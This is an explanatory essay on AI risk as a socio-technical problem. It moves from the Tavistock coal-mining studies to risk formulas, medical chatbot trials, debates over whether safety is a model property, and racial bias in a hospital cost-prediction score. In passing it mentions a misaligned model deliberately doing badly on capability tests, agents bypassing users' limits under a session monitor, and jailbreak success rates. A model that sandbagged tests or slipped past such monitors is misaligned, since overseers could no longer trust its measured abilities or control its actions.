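# AI risk as a socio-technical problem: how technical and societal risks interact

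## What does it mean to call AI a socio-technical system?

A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations and technology whose results depend on how all of them work together. An airline's safety, for example, depends on the aircraft, but also on how crews report faults, how much time mechanics get and whether the regulator carries out its inspections. People who call artificial intelligence (AI) socio-technical are claiming that how much harm an AI system does depends on its code and data, and also on who uses it, for what purpose, and who can catch its mistakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this view in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature".

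The idea comes from coal mining, and the mines are still a good place to see what it asserts.

### The coal mines

A group of therapists, researchers and consultants founded the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London in 1946. They had developed techniques for helping war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life. According to *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006), they thought the same techniques could improve industrial work, much of which they considered degrading. They found an opportunity in coal mining. Britain had just nationalised its mines and needed cheap fuel for reconstruction. But Eric Trist, a founding member of the institute, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that output was not keeping up with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. In 1949 his colleague Ken Bamforth,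 a former miner, revisited the South Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked, and the two began to study how machinery had changed the work there.

Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study in *Human Relations* examined how mechanisation changed coal mining. Before mechanisation, small teams dug coal by hand from short faces, and each team did the whole job and managed itself. The "longwall" method put machinery along one very long face and divided the work among three shifts, with each man doing one task. Nobody at the face could follow the whole job any more, so supervisors took over coordination and, by Trist's account, became coercive. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast guide to the article, the new method was more efficient, but the loss of the old bonds led to low morale, infighting, blame and resistance.

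Bamforth had come across evidence on his visit that machines alone were not the problem. In a new seam called the Haighmoor, better roof control had made shorter faces possible, and the miners had brought back self-governing teams at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high, while the conventional parts of the same pit had all the industry's usual troubles. The regional coal board, which wanted tighter managerial control, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in print, so the 1951 article covers only conventional longwall working.

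Trist concluded that the social and technical sides of work had to be designed together. He saw both people and equipment as inputs, and thought that economic performance and job satisfaction both depended on the "goodness of fit" between them. Engineers had been choosing the machinery first and then accepting whatever organisation it seemed to require; if the workers suffered, the company could make it up to them later with better pay or friendlier managers. Trist proposed the term "socio-technical systems" for work organisations in 1950. Mumford gives the movement's aim as "the joint optimization of the social and technical systems".

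The Haighmoor was weak evidence by itself, since its faces were shorter as well as differently run. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, came much closer to a controlled comparison. It compared two longwall panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits in the Durham coalfield, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay sheet. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they didn't much mind leaving coal for someone else to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton, and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who had to remove them. The men on the next shift got extra pay for clearing up, so they had no reason to object. About a third of all time at the face went on work of this kind or on stoppages. On the other panel, 41 men shared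 one pay sheet equally and rotated through tasks and shifts by a scheme of their own, and the wasted time almost disappeared.

The conventional panel produced 67% of its estimated potential, or 78% after adjusting for its worse haulage, while the self-governing panel produced 95%. Workers missed 20.0% of possible shifts on the conventional panel and 8.2% on the self-governing one. The part of this absence most relevant to risk was due to accidents, which accounted for 6.8% of possible shifts on the conventional panel and 3.2% on the self-governing one. An engineer who inspected only the cutting machines could not have predicted this difference.

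Trist and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared one panel of each kind, which they thought could establish the direction of the effect but not its size. The self-governing team had also picked its own members, so some of the gap may be due to who joined. The result did not change the industry. The Coal Board did not dispute it but had other priorities. The wider movement did well in the 1970s, then gave way to cost-cutting in the 1980s and 1990s.

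The term's meaning has shifted as people have applied it to AI. The Tavistock researchers wanted better output and better jobs, and the people in the systems they studied were mostly the workers who ran the machinery. Writers on AI mostly want to know what could go wrong, and they also include people who never touch the system, such as a patient whose dose it helps to set. They have kept the finding from Durham that the same equipment can give very different results, including different accident records, when people are organized differently.

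### Model, system and context

Suppose a company trains a language model, and someone asks it how much of a drug to give a child.

The **model** is the trained component that turns the question into an answer. The **AI system** is the model together with whatever its builders put around it, such as a chat window, a connection to a drug database, standing instructions, and a filter that blocks answers about the most dangerous medicines. The **deployment context** is everything about the use, including who is asking and about which patient, whether anyone checks the answer before the child gets the dose, how rushed the users are, what rules apply to them, and whether they can undo a mistake. The same model can be part of one system that looks up doses in the database and another that doesn't, and the same system can be used in a hospital pharmacy or in a phone app open to everyone.

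NIST defines an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs such as predictions or recommendations for a given set of objectives. This definition leaves out the people who use the system, such as pharmacists. Strictly, then, the AI system is the technical part of a socio-technical system, and NIST's description of AI systems as socio-technical is a little loose. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) distinguishes the two more clearly, using "AI system" for the software and "AI-enabled system" for the software together with its operators and other equipment. It acknowledges that calling the larger arrangement socio-technical is an interpretation others may not share.

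Different people usually hold the information needed to judge an AI system's risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that developers often have no information about how others will use their system, and that an organisation deploying somebody else's model may not realise that its use carries risks the developer never considered. When a hospital uses a model, for example, the company that trained it knows its error rate and the hospital knows how carefully its pharmacists check the output, but quite possibly nobody knows both.

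### Three ways to write down a risk

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, though NIST doesn't require this, and multiplying loses information. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of harming ten people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of harming a thousand both give an expected 0.1 people harmed, but few hospitals would treat the two risks the same way.

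Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a definition in 1981 that keeps such cases apart. In the form that Flehmig and colleagues use, risk is a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Each *s* is a scenario, *f* is its likelihood and *c* its consequences, which may be of several kinds. One triplet for the dosage model might include a scenario in which the model misplaces a decimal point, a tired nurse copies the figure, and the second check that should have caught the error doesn't happen. The formula has no term for "context", but nobody could describe this scenario without context such as the nurse, the shift and the checking procedure.

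A third version brings some of this into the open. Dan Hendrycks, in a 2024 textbook on AI safety, sums over hazards, meaning sources of possible harm such as a model's tendency to make a certain error:

Risk = Σₕ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

P(h) is the probability of hazardous event *h*, and severity is how bad the event is. Exposure is how many people or processes the hazard reaches, and how often. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms them, given their defences and means of recovery.

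To see the factors at work, suppose the model gives wrong dosage advice in 1% of its answers. Pharmacists put 1,000 questions to it a day and catch 95% of its errors. Members of the public put 1,000,000 questions to it and catch 20%. (The figures are invented, and they treat every error as equally severe.)

| | Pharmacists | Lay users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a day | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers, at 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
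| Share of errors caught | 95% | 20% |
| Errors that get through each day | 0.5 | 8,000 |

The model is identical in both columns, but 16,000 times as many errors get through in the second. Volume accounts for a factor of 1,000, since the public asks a thousand times as many questions. The remaining factor of 16 comes from vulnerability, because lay users miss 80% of errors and pharmacists miss 5%. Per question, the risk is one uncaught error in 2,000 for the pharmacists and one in 125 for the public. Keeping the two factors separate is useful because a product can reach a thousand times more people without becoming more dangerous to each of them.

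The table also shows how much different safety measures would help. Halving the model's error rate would cut the public's uncaught errors from 8,000 a day to 4,000. Getting lay users to catch errors as well as pharmacists do, perhaps by sending doubtful answers to a pharmacist, would cut them to 500. To get the same result by improving the model alone, its developers would have to cut its error rate to a sixteenth. But a more accurate model reduces errors in both columns and everywhere else people use it, whereas a checking procedure helps only where somebody has set one up.

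So far, the formula multiplies factors, and context determines some of their values. Flehmig and colleagues think this is not enough. They looked through standards and research on risk assessment and found no formula, including Hendrycks's, with an explicit term for how well technology, operators and organisation fit together. They propose adding such a term, a "socio-technical alignment" factor between 0 and 2, where values below 1 lower the risk and values above 1 raise it.

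Their example is a liquid hydrogen refuelling station for ships. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds, so operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Engineers then add one safeguard that monitors the AI system and another that checks its input data. A conventional analysis would find that this lowers the risk, because the system misses fewer leaks. But the operators now have more complicated signals to interpret. If nobody has explained what the monitor does, or what to do when it contradicts the AI system, they may respond worse than before, and the safeguards could leave the station less safe.

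The new factor isn't much use yet, because Flehmig and colleagues offer no tested way to measure it and their case study contains no numbers. They concede that the standard equation can already include these influences implicitly, but they worry that assessors will overlook influences that aren't named in it. That seems right for the dosage example too. The pharmacists' 95% already reflects their training, their workload and how far they trust the model, but an assessor can write down that figure without examining any of these influences.

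A more serious difficulty is that the factors can change together. Suppose the developers halve the model's error rate to 0.5%. The pharmacists notice that it is nearly always right, begin to skim, and now catch 85% of errors instead of 95%. Of 1,000 questions a day, five get wrong answers, and an average of 0.75 of those get through, up from 0.5 before the improvement. An assessor who updated the model's error rate but not the pharmacists' catch rate would have reported that the risk had halved, when it had risen. Whether pharmacists would relax that much would have to be tested, but Flehmig and colleagues raise a similar possibility in an example where a culture of complacency can arise unexpectedly when untrained, inattentive operators work with a highly reliable AI system.

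### A weak claim and a strong one

NIST's fuller statement is that AI risks "can emerge from the interplay of technical aspects combined with societal factors". The factors it lists are how people use a system, how it interacts with other AI systems, who operates it, and the social context around it. NIST also sorts risks by time span, likelihood, reach and impact, and is now revising the framework. The quoted wording can cover two rather different claims.

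The weak reading is that context matters as well as the model, which anyone who accepts the table above already accepts. NIST's wording requires nothing stronger, since its sentence says "can" and it cautions only that laboratory measurements "may differ" from the risks of real use. The weak reading also suits people who test models, because they can measure the 1% while somebody else measures the exposure and the catch rate, and the results go into the same formula.

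On the strong reading of "socio-technical", a risk cannot be stated without its context. A 1% error rate, for example, describes a hazard. It can be called a risk, high or low, only once we specify who is asking the questions and who is checking the answers. NIST leans towards this reading when it tells organisations to rank their risks "within a given context of use".

Taken literally, the strong reading is close to true by definition. Risk includes consequences for people, so every statement of risk depends on assumptions about the world outside the model. A defender of purely technical assessment can accept this and change very little, because an assessor could pick one standard context, or the worst plausible one, and rate every model against it. Car makers similarly report fuel economy on a standard driving cycle that no actual driver follows.

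The strong reading is therefore interesting only if realistic contexts differ so much, or the factors depend on each other so heavily, that a standard context gives the wrong answer to questions people care about, such as which of two models is safer to deploy. The skimming pharmacists are a small example, since the ranking of the two models flips when the pharmacists' behaviour changes. A case against the strong reading would be a hazard whose risk is about the same in every realistic context, because the harm is so severe and so hard to catch that it hardly matters who is asking.

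## Can a model's risk be read from tests of the model alone?

In most tests of an AI model, the tester gives it a set of questions or cases, compares its answers with the correct ones and reports a score. Critics give four reasons why such a score isn't enough to establish how risky the model is. First, the same error rates produce different results in different populations. Second, the outcome depends on what people do with the model's answer. Third, the model often lacks the facts that separate a harmful request from a harmless one. Fourth, a system can do harm even when each of its parts, including the model, works exactly as specified. Each reason could hold without the others, and some are stronger objections to model testing than others.

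### The same error rates in different populations

Suppose a detector for benefit fraud or a disease catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If an agency runs it on 10,000 people with a base rate of 3%, meaning that 300 of them are true cases, it catches 270 of those and wrongly flags 485 of the other 9,700 people. Of its 755 flags, 36% are right. With a base rate of 30%, the same detector catches 2,700 of 3,000 true cases and wrongly flags 350 of the other 7,000 people, so 89% of its 3,050 flags are right.

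An investigator who learned to trust the flags where fraud was common, and then moved to a district where it was rare, would wrongly suspect nearly two of every three people flagged. In general,

share of flags that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where *s* is the share of true cases the detector catches, *f* is its false positive rate and *b* is the base rate. For this detector, flags are more often wrong than right whenever the base rate is below about 5.3%.

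A defender of model testing can reply that the test measured *s* and *f* correctly, and that the agency only has to supply *b*, which it may well know, and do the arithmetic.

But the missing number can also change which of two detectors is better. A second, stricter detector catches only 70% of true cases but wrongly flags only 1% of the rest (these figures are invented too). The two detectors each screen 10,000 people.

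| Detector | Base rate | True cases missed | People wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 3% | 30 | 485 | 515 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 3% | 90 | 97 | 187 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 30% | 300 | 350 | 650 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 30% | 900 | 70 | 970 |

The stricter detector makes far fewer errors than the first at a base rate of 3% and far more at 30%. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case is ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the first detector does better even at 3%, with a weighted error total of 785 against 997 for the stricter one.

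So no single score can rank the two detectors for every user. But if a test report gives both error rates, each user can rank the detectors using their own base rate and their judgement about which mistakes matter more. The need for a local base rate is therefore only a weak reason to distrust tests of models. A more serious problem is that the error rates themselves often change from place to place, because they differ between groups of people. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of one population may wrongly flag 8% of another.

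### People between the answer and the outcome

An agency can often look up a base rate, but it is much harder to guess what people will type into a chatbot and how they will interpret the reply. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

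Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home must decide whether to get medical help, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model: GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

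When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The models alone correctly said what to do about the symptoms 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

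The fall of 60 percentage points that people quote is in naming the condition. The course of action matters more for a patient's safety, and the score for that fell by about 12 points, from a level that was already poor. Testing the models alone would have given some warning of this poor score, if the tester had asked about courses of action as well as diagnoses.

The researchers could also see where the information went missing, because they had the transcripts.

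| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Some of the loss came from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The rest of the loss came from the models' replies and how people used them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,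 but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

In the table, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions when tested alone, but the best at mentioning them to people. The margins of error overlap, so this may be chance. If the result held up, it would support the strong reading of "socio-technical", because testing the models alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

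Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict how well people did when using the models. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

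The trial has limits. Its participants were acting out a written case and were not ill or frightened. The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance but added the tests of the models alone afterwards. The biggest limit is the trial's age, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 and the three models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether people using them will do better too.

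Newer models do well on exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a comparison in which Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing-exam questions correctly. Models seem to be improving more slowly at advising people when to seek care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, from February 2026, tested 22 ChatGPT models without human users. The best got 74% right, and newer models were no better overall. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that a test's format influences how many failures it records, so even the results of tests without human users depend partly on the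 tester's choices.

Studies that involve people give a more mixed picture than the Oxford trial. *SymptomAI* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offered AI symptom assessment through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI agents. Agents that first interviewed users properly about their symptoms diagnosed substantially better than agents that let the user steer, as most consumer chatbots do. In a blinded comparison, the agents' diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the study relied on participants' own reports for the correct diagnoses. Designers can therefore recover much of the information people forget to give. However, the study measured the agents' diagnoses, and in the Oxford trial just as much was lost afterwards, when participants had to act on correct suggestions.

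Results also depend on who the user is. In a randomised trial of 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. Medical students presumably know which findings to give the model and can recognise a good answer. Outside medicine, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people gained 16 to 24 percentage points on average from working with AI, even when the model was weaker than a typical person working alone. It also found that people varied widely in how far they deferred to the AI.

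Giving people a model therefore made them worse at naming a condition in Oxford's trial and much better in the students' trial, and nobody could have used the model's own score to predict which would happen. None of the newer studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a 2026 model, so the gap may have shrunk. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think it hasn't closed. It analysed 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found the same habit of leaving out context, along with leading questions that invite the model to agree. The evidence is also thinner than the number of publications suggests. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, most studies of people seeking health information from chatbots assess the chatbot's output or ask users for their opinions, and few observe what people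 do.

The natural remedy is to include people in the test. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior author on the Oxford trial, compares this to clinical trials for new medicines. This approach is sensible, but it no longer tests the model alone.

### Facts the model doesn't have

Patients leave things out because they don't know what matters, and people with bad intentions do it on purpose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based an argument on this in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*.

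Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may only mention a close project deadline and ask the recipient to click for details, as many honest emails do. The web page behind the link makes it an attack, and the model writing the email has no access to that page. The only way to make the model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same holds for biological weapons, because most of the questions a would-be terrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions. It also holds for disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing later.

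They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. This is also why they think testers should ask how much a model adds to what attackers could already do, rather than whether anyone can misuse it, since the answer to that is always yes.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without further information. They say the same about reproducing memorised copyrighted material. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan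 and Kapoor accept this as a reasonable trade, because refusing every such request does much less harm than refusing every request to write an email. These cases suggest a more exact rule than the essay's title does, namely that safety can be built into a model when harmful requests look different from harmless ones, or when refusing both does little harm.

The essay is mostly about misuse. It says its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and it excludes overreliance on flawed medical advice, where it says studying models makes sense. That exclusion seems too large a concession given the Oxford trial, in which users still made mistakes even though the models could give the right answers.

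Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment context, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless, and O'Keefe agrees that some measures belong outside the model.

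They are also partly answering different questions. O'Keefe discusses where to intervene, while the essay also makes a claim about where risk can be assessed. The two positions are compatible. Lowering a car's top speed makes it safer in every town, but nobody can work out from the top speed how many pedestrians the car will hit.

Later work has made O'Keefe's point more concrete. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for "capability control", meaning hard limits on what a model does that hold even when someone deliberately tries to get around them. Developers can leave material out of the training data, alter the trained model, or add filters around it. The first two change the model itself. If it never learned how to do something dangerous, developers don't need to work out who is asking. But as Narayanan and Kapoor described, a legitimate researcher asking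 the same question gets no help either.

The phishing example dates from 2024, when the typical case was a chatbot answering one request at a time. Current products may remember earlier conversations, and agents can carry out a whole project with software tools. An agent that writes the email, builds a page imitating a bank's login screen and registers the web address handles the parts that reveal the fraud. Providers can also look at more than single requests. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to work better than refusals, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes the resulting attack.

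Providers could also check who the user is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems usually infer a user's purpose from the text of the request, which an attacker can make up. It proposes checking something harder to fake, such as the user's identity or employer, before releasing answers in risky categories. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole session and can pause it. The monitor looks for agents bypassing their users' limits rather than for malicious users, but it uses the same kind of information, a sequence of actions that may each look harmless alone. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, so it changed both the model and the system around it.

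These measures leave gaps. A criminal can get the email from one service and build the web page with another, or spread the work over several accounts. An identity check does not help if the criminal has taken over a verified account. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave out the monitor.

Where the measures work, software can now make some judgements about misuse that a chatbot seemed unable to make in 2024, which weakens one of the essay's claims. But the software relies on account records, identity checks and logs of tool use, all of which lie outside the model, and this supports another of the essay's claims. A test of the model alone would overstate the risk of a closely monitored product and could understate the risk of an agent with an email account and a budget.

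### When every part works

In the examples so far, someone has made a mistake or intends harm. Engineers in the system safety tradition, which studies accidents in complex systems, argue that accidents can happen without either. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and the tradition's best-known advocate, calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts work together and can't be judged by inspecting each part separately.

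A model can pass every test of its own performance and still be part of an unsafe system. Suppose a model that advises on children's medicines gives the total daily amount, but the pharmacy's software reads it as the amount for a single dose. A child who takes the drug four times a day would get four times the right amount, even though both programs followed their specifications. Conversely, a model that often fails can be part of a safe system if the system reliably catches the failures.

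Safety engineers traditionally assess a product in the place where people will use it, an approach that *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls "downstream" safety. The same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can exert. In the factory maintenance staff are most at risk, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Car engineers used to look only for failures and tended to assume that a vehicle was safe when it did what its designers intended. They now explicitly check whether it is.

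An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University applies the same thinking to AI policy. It endorses the argument of Roel Dobbe, a researcher on AI and system safety, that people who treat safety as a property of an AI system are really talking about reliability. It adds that developers who each reduce the hazards in their own component may not reduce harm overall. The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood control, although weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Inspecting only the levees would have missed much of what went wrong in New Orleans, but concern about the levees would still have been justified.

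A model's error rate in tests doesn't set an upper limit on the harm it can do. A model that is wrong in 1% of its answers can harm users through more than 1% of them, because correct answers can also lead to harm, as with the child in the pharmacy example who gets an overdose. In the Oxford trial, the models failed to name a relevant condition about 5% of the time, and their users failed to name one more than 65% of the time.

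Tests of what a model is able to do give a better limit. If no amount of prompting can get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it won't explain this to a student or a terrorist. McDermid and colleagues call this kind of work "upstream" safety. Their example is Google DeepMind, which defines thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and tests whether its models are getting close. A developer can use such tests in a safety case, the structured argument that engineers give regulators to show that a system is acceptably safe. In one kind of safety case for AI, an "inability" argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. Because that claim doesn't depend on base rates, confused users or hidden intentions, it is the best available reply to the view that risk can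 never be stated without context.

A test that finds a dangerous ability reveals little about how much harm will follow, because that depends on who has access to the model and what else they would need. If testers could reliably show that the ability was absent, they could rule out harm from it in every setting. But they can never quite show this, only that they failed to bring the ability out. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a strong case that a model lacks an ability without fully understanding its inner workings, which they consider unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, might also do badly on tests on purpose.

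A model can also show new abilities after it is tested. *Management of substrate sensitive AI capabilities* describes "scaffolding shifts", in which somebody connects an unchanged model to new tools that unlock abilities it did not show before. A test without those tools is weak evidence of what the model can do with them.

Models are also getting more capable, so developers can truthfully name fewer things that their models are unable to do. Inability is the safety claim that rests most fully on tests of the model, and it is likely to be the first that developers lose. In the scheme that McDermid and colleagues discuss, a developer that can no longer argue inability can argue that its controls would stop the harm, that the model can be trusted to behave as intended, or that a credible AI adviser has judged the model safe. The argument about controls is about a system that includes more than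 the model.

Developers may find it hard to test against a few standard contexts instead, judging by a similar approach in the car industry. One of the industry's standards lets engineers analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the York researchers advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several different layouts, and found that allowing for every layout was more complicated than analysing one actual design. The difficulty may be greater for a general-purpose language model, which people put to far more uses than an electric motor.

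It is hard to say whether a test result is good without a context. Safety engineers may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. Tests of language models have found that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues call this a very long way from acceptable, but then question that judgement because it depends on what a successful jailbreak allows someone to do.

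They would like the two kinds of work to inform each other. Developers would report the general ways in which a model goes wrong, and the engineers building a particular product would work out which of these matter for it. How to do this is still a research question. In their example, a developer may know that a model gets worse when the world looks different from its training data. The engineers building a self-driving car would then work out whether this makes the car dangerous when it crosses from France into Germany. That depends on whether the road signs differ, whether matching signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are large enough for the car to detect in time.

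## How does unfair treatment arise from where and how a system is used?

An AI system's mistakes often fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Treatment is unfair when people who are alike in the way that matters, such as how ill they are, fare differently depending on their race, sex or nationality. Sometimes this happens because a model learned from prejudiced data, but it can also happen for other reasons. One American hospital score was calculated without information about race and predicted what its developer wanted it to predict about equally well for Black and White patients, yet its use still gave healthier White patients priority over sicker Black patients.

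One way to find the source of such a harm is to ask what would have prevented it. The harm came from the model if a different model, used in the same way, would have prevented it, and from the use if the same model would have been harmless at another setting or in another job. Often either change would have worked, which means the harm came from both.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used score along with its inputs and the patients' later records.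 Outsiders can rarely get this data for a commercial product.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

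The developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did this well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, jobs that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whichever reasons apply, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are, and predicting spending more accurately won't correct this.

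The researchers estimated the effect of a better target in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score is unlikely to match that result, because it has to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual illnesses. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. The top group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

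The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the data and training process but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

So a technical change to one variable repaired much of a harm that had social causes. But somebody had to understand that spending on a patient depends on more than how ill the patient is to know which variable to change. The industry's usual tests would not have revealed the problem, since a leading evaluation of ten such algorithms measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The change did nothing to reduce the spending gap.

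The harm came from both the model and its use. A different prediction target would have prevented most of it, and the original score would have been much less objectionable if hospitals had used it only to forecast their budgets. But financial uses can also keep such gaps in place. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that this can happen with payments to Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people), which also follow past spending.

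Optum, the company behind the score, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It argued that cost was one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. According to the civil liberties group NYCLU, New York State officials asked Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2020 Milliman, which sells other risk scores, tested its own scores for racial bias with similar measures. A 2025 analysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, found that high-risk Black and White patients were measurably different when a score predicted cost and similar when it predicted chronic conditions.

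Care management programmes for Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital and emergency visits, according to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026). Sheth and colleagues tested choosing patients by how much they were predicted to benefit from the programme instead. A comatose patient on a ventilator will be very expensive, for example, but a care coordinator can do little to change that. One group of clinics in Washington State switched to ranking patients by predicted benefit, while another kept ranking them by risk. Among 9,266 patients, the switch was associated with 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, with similar effects across racial groups.

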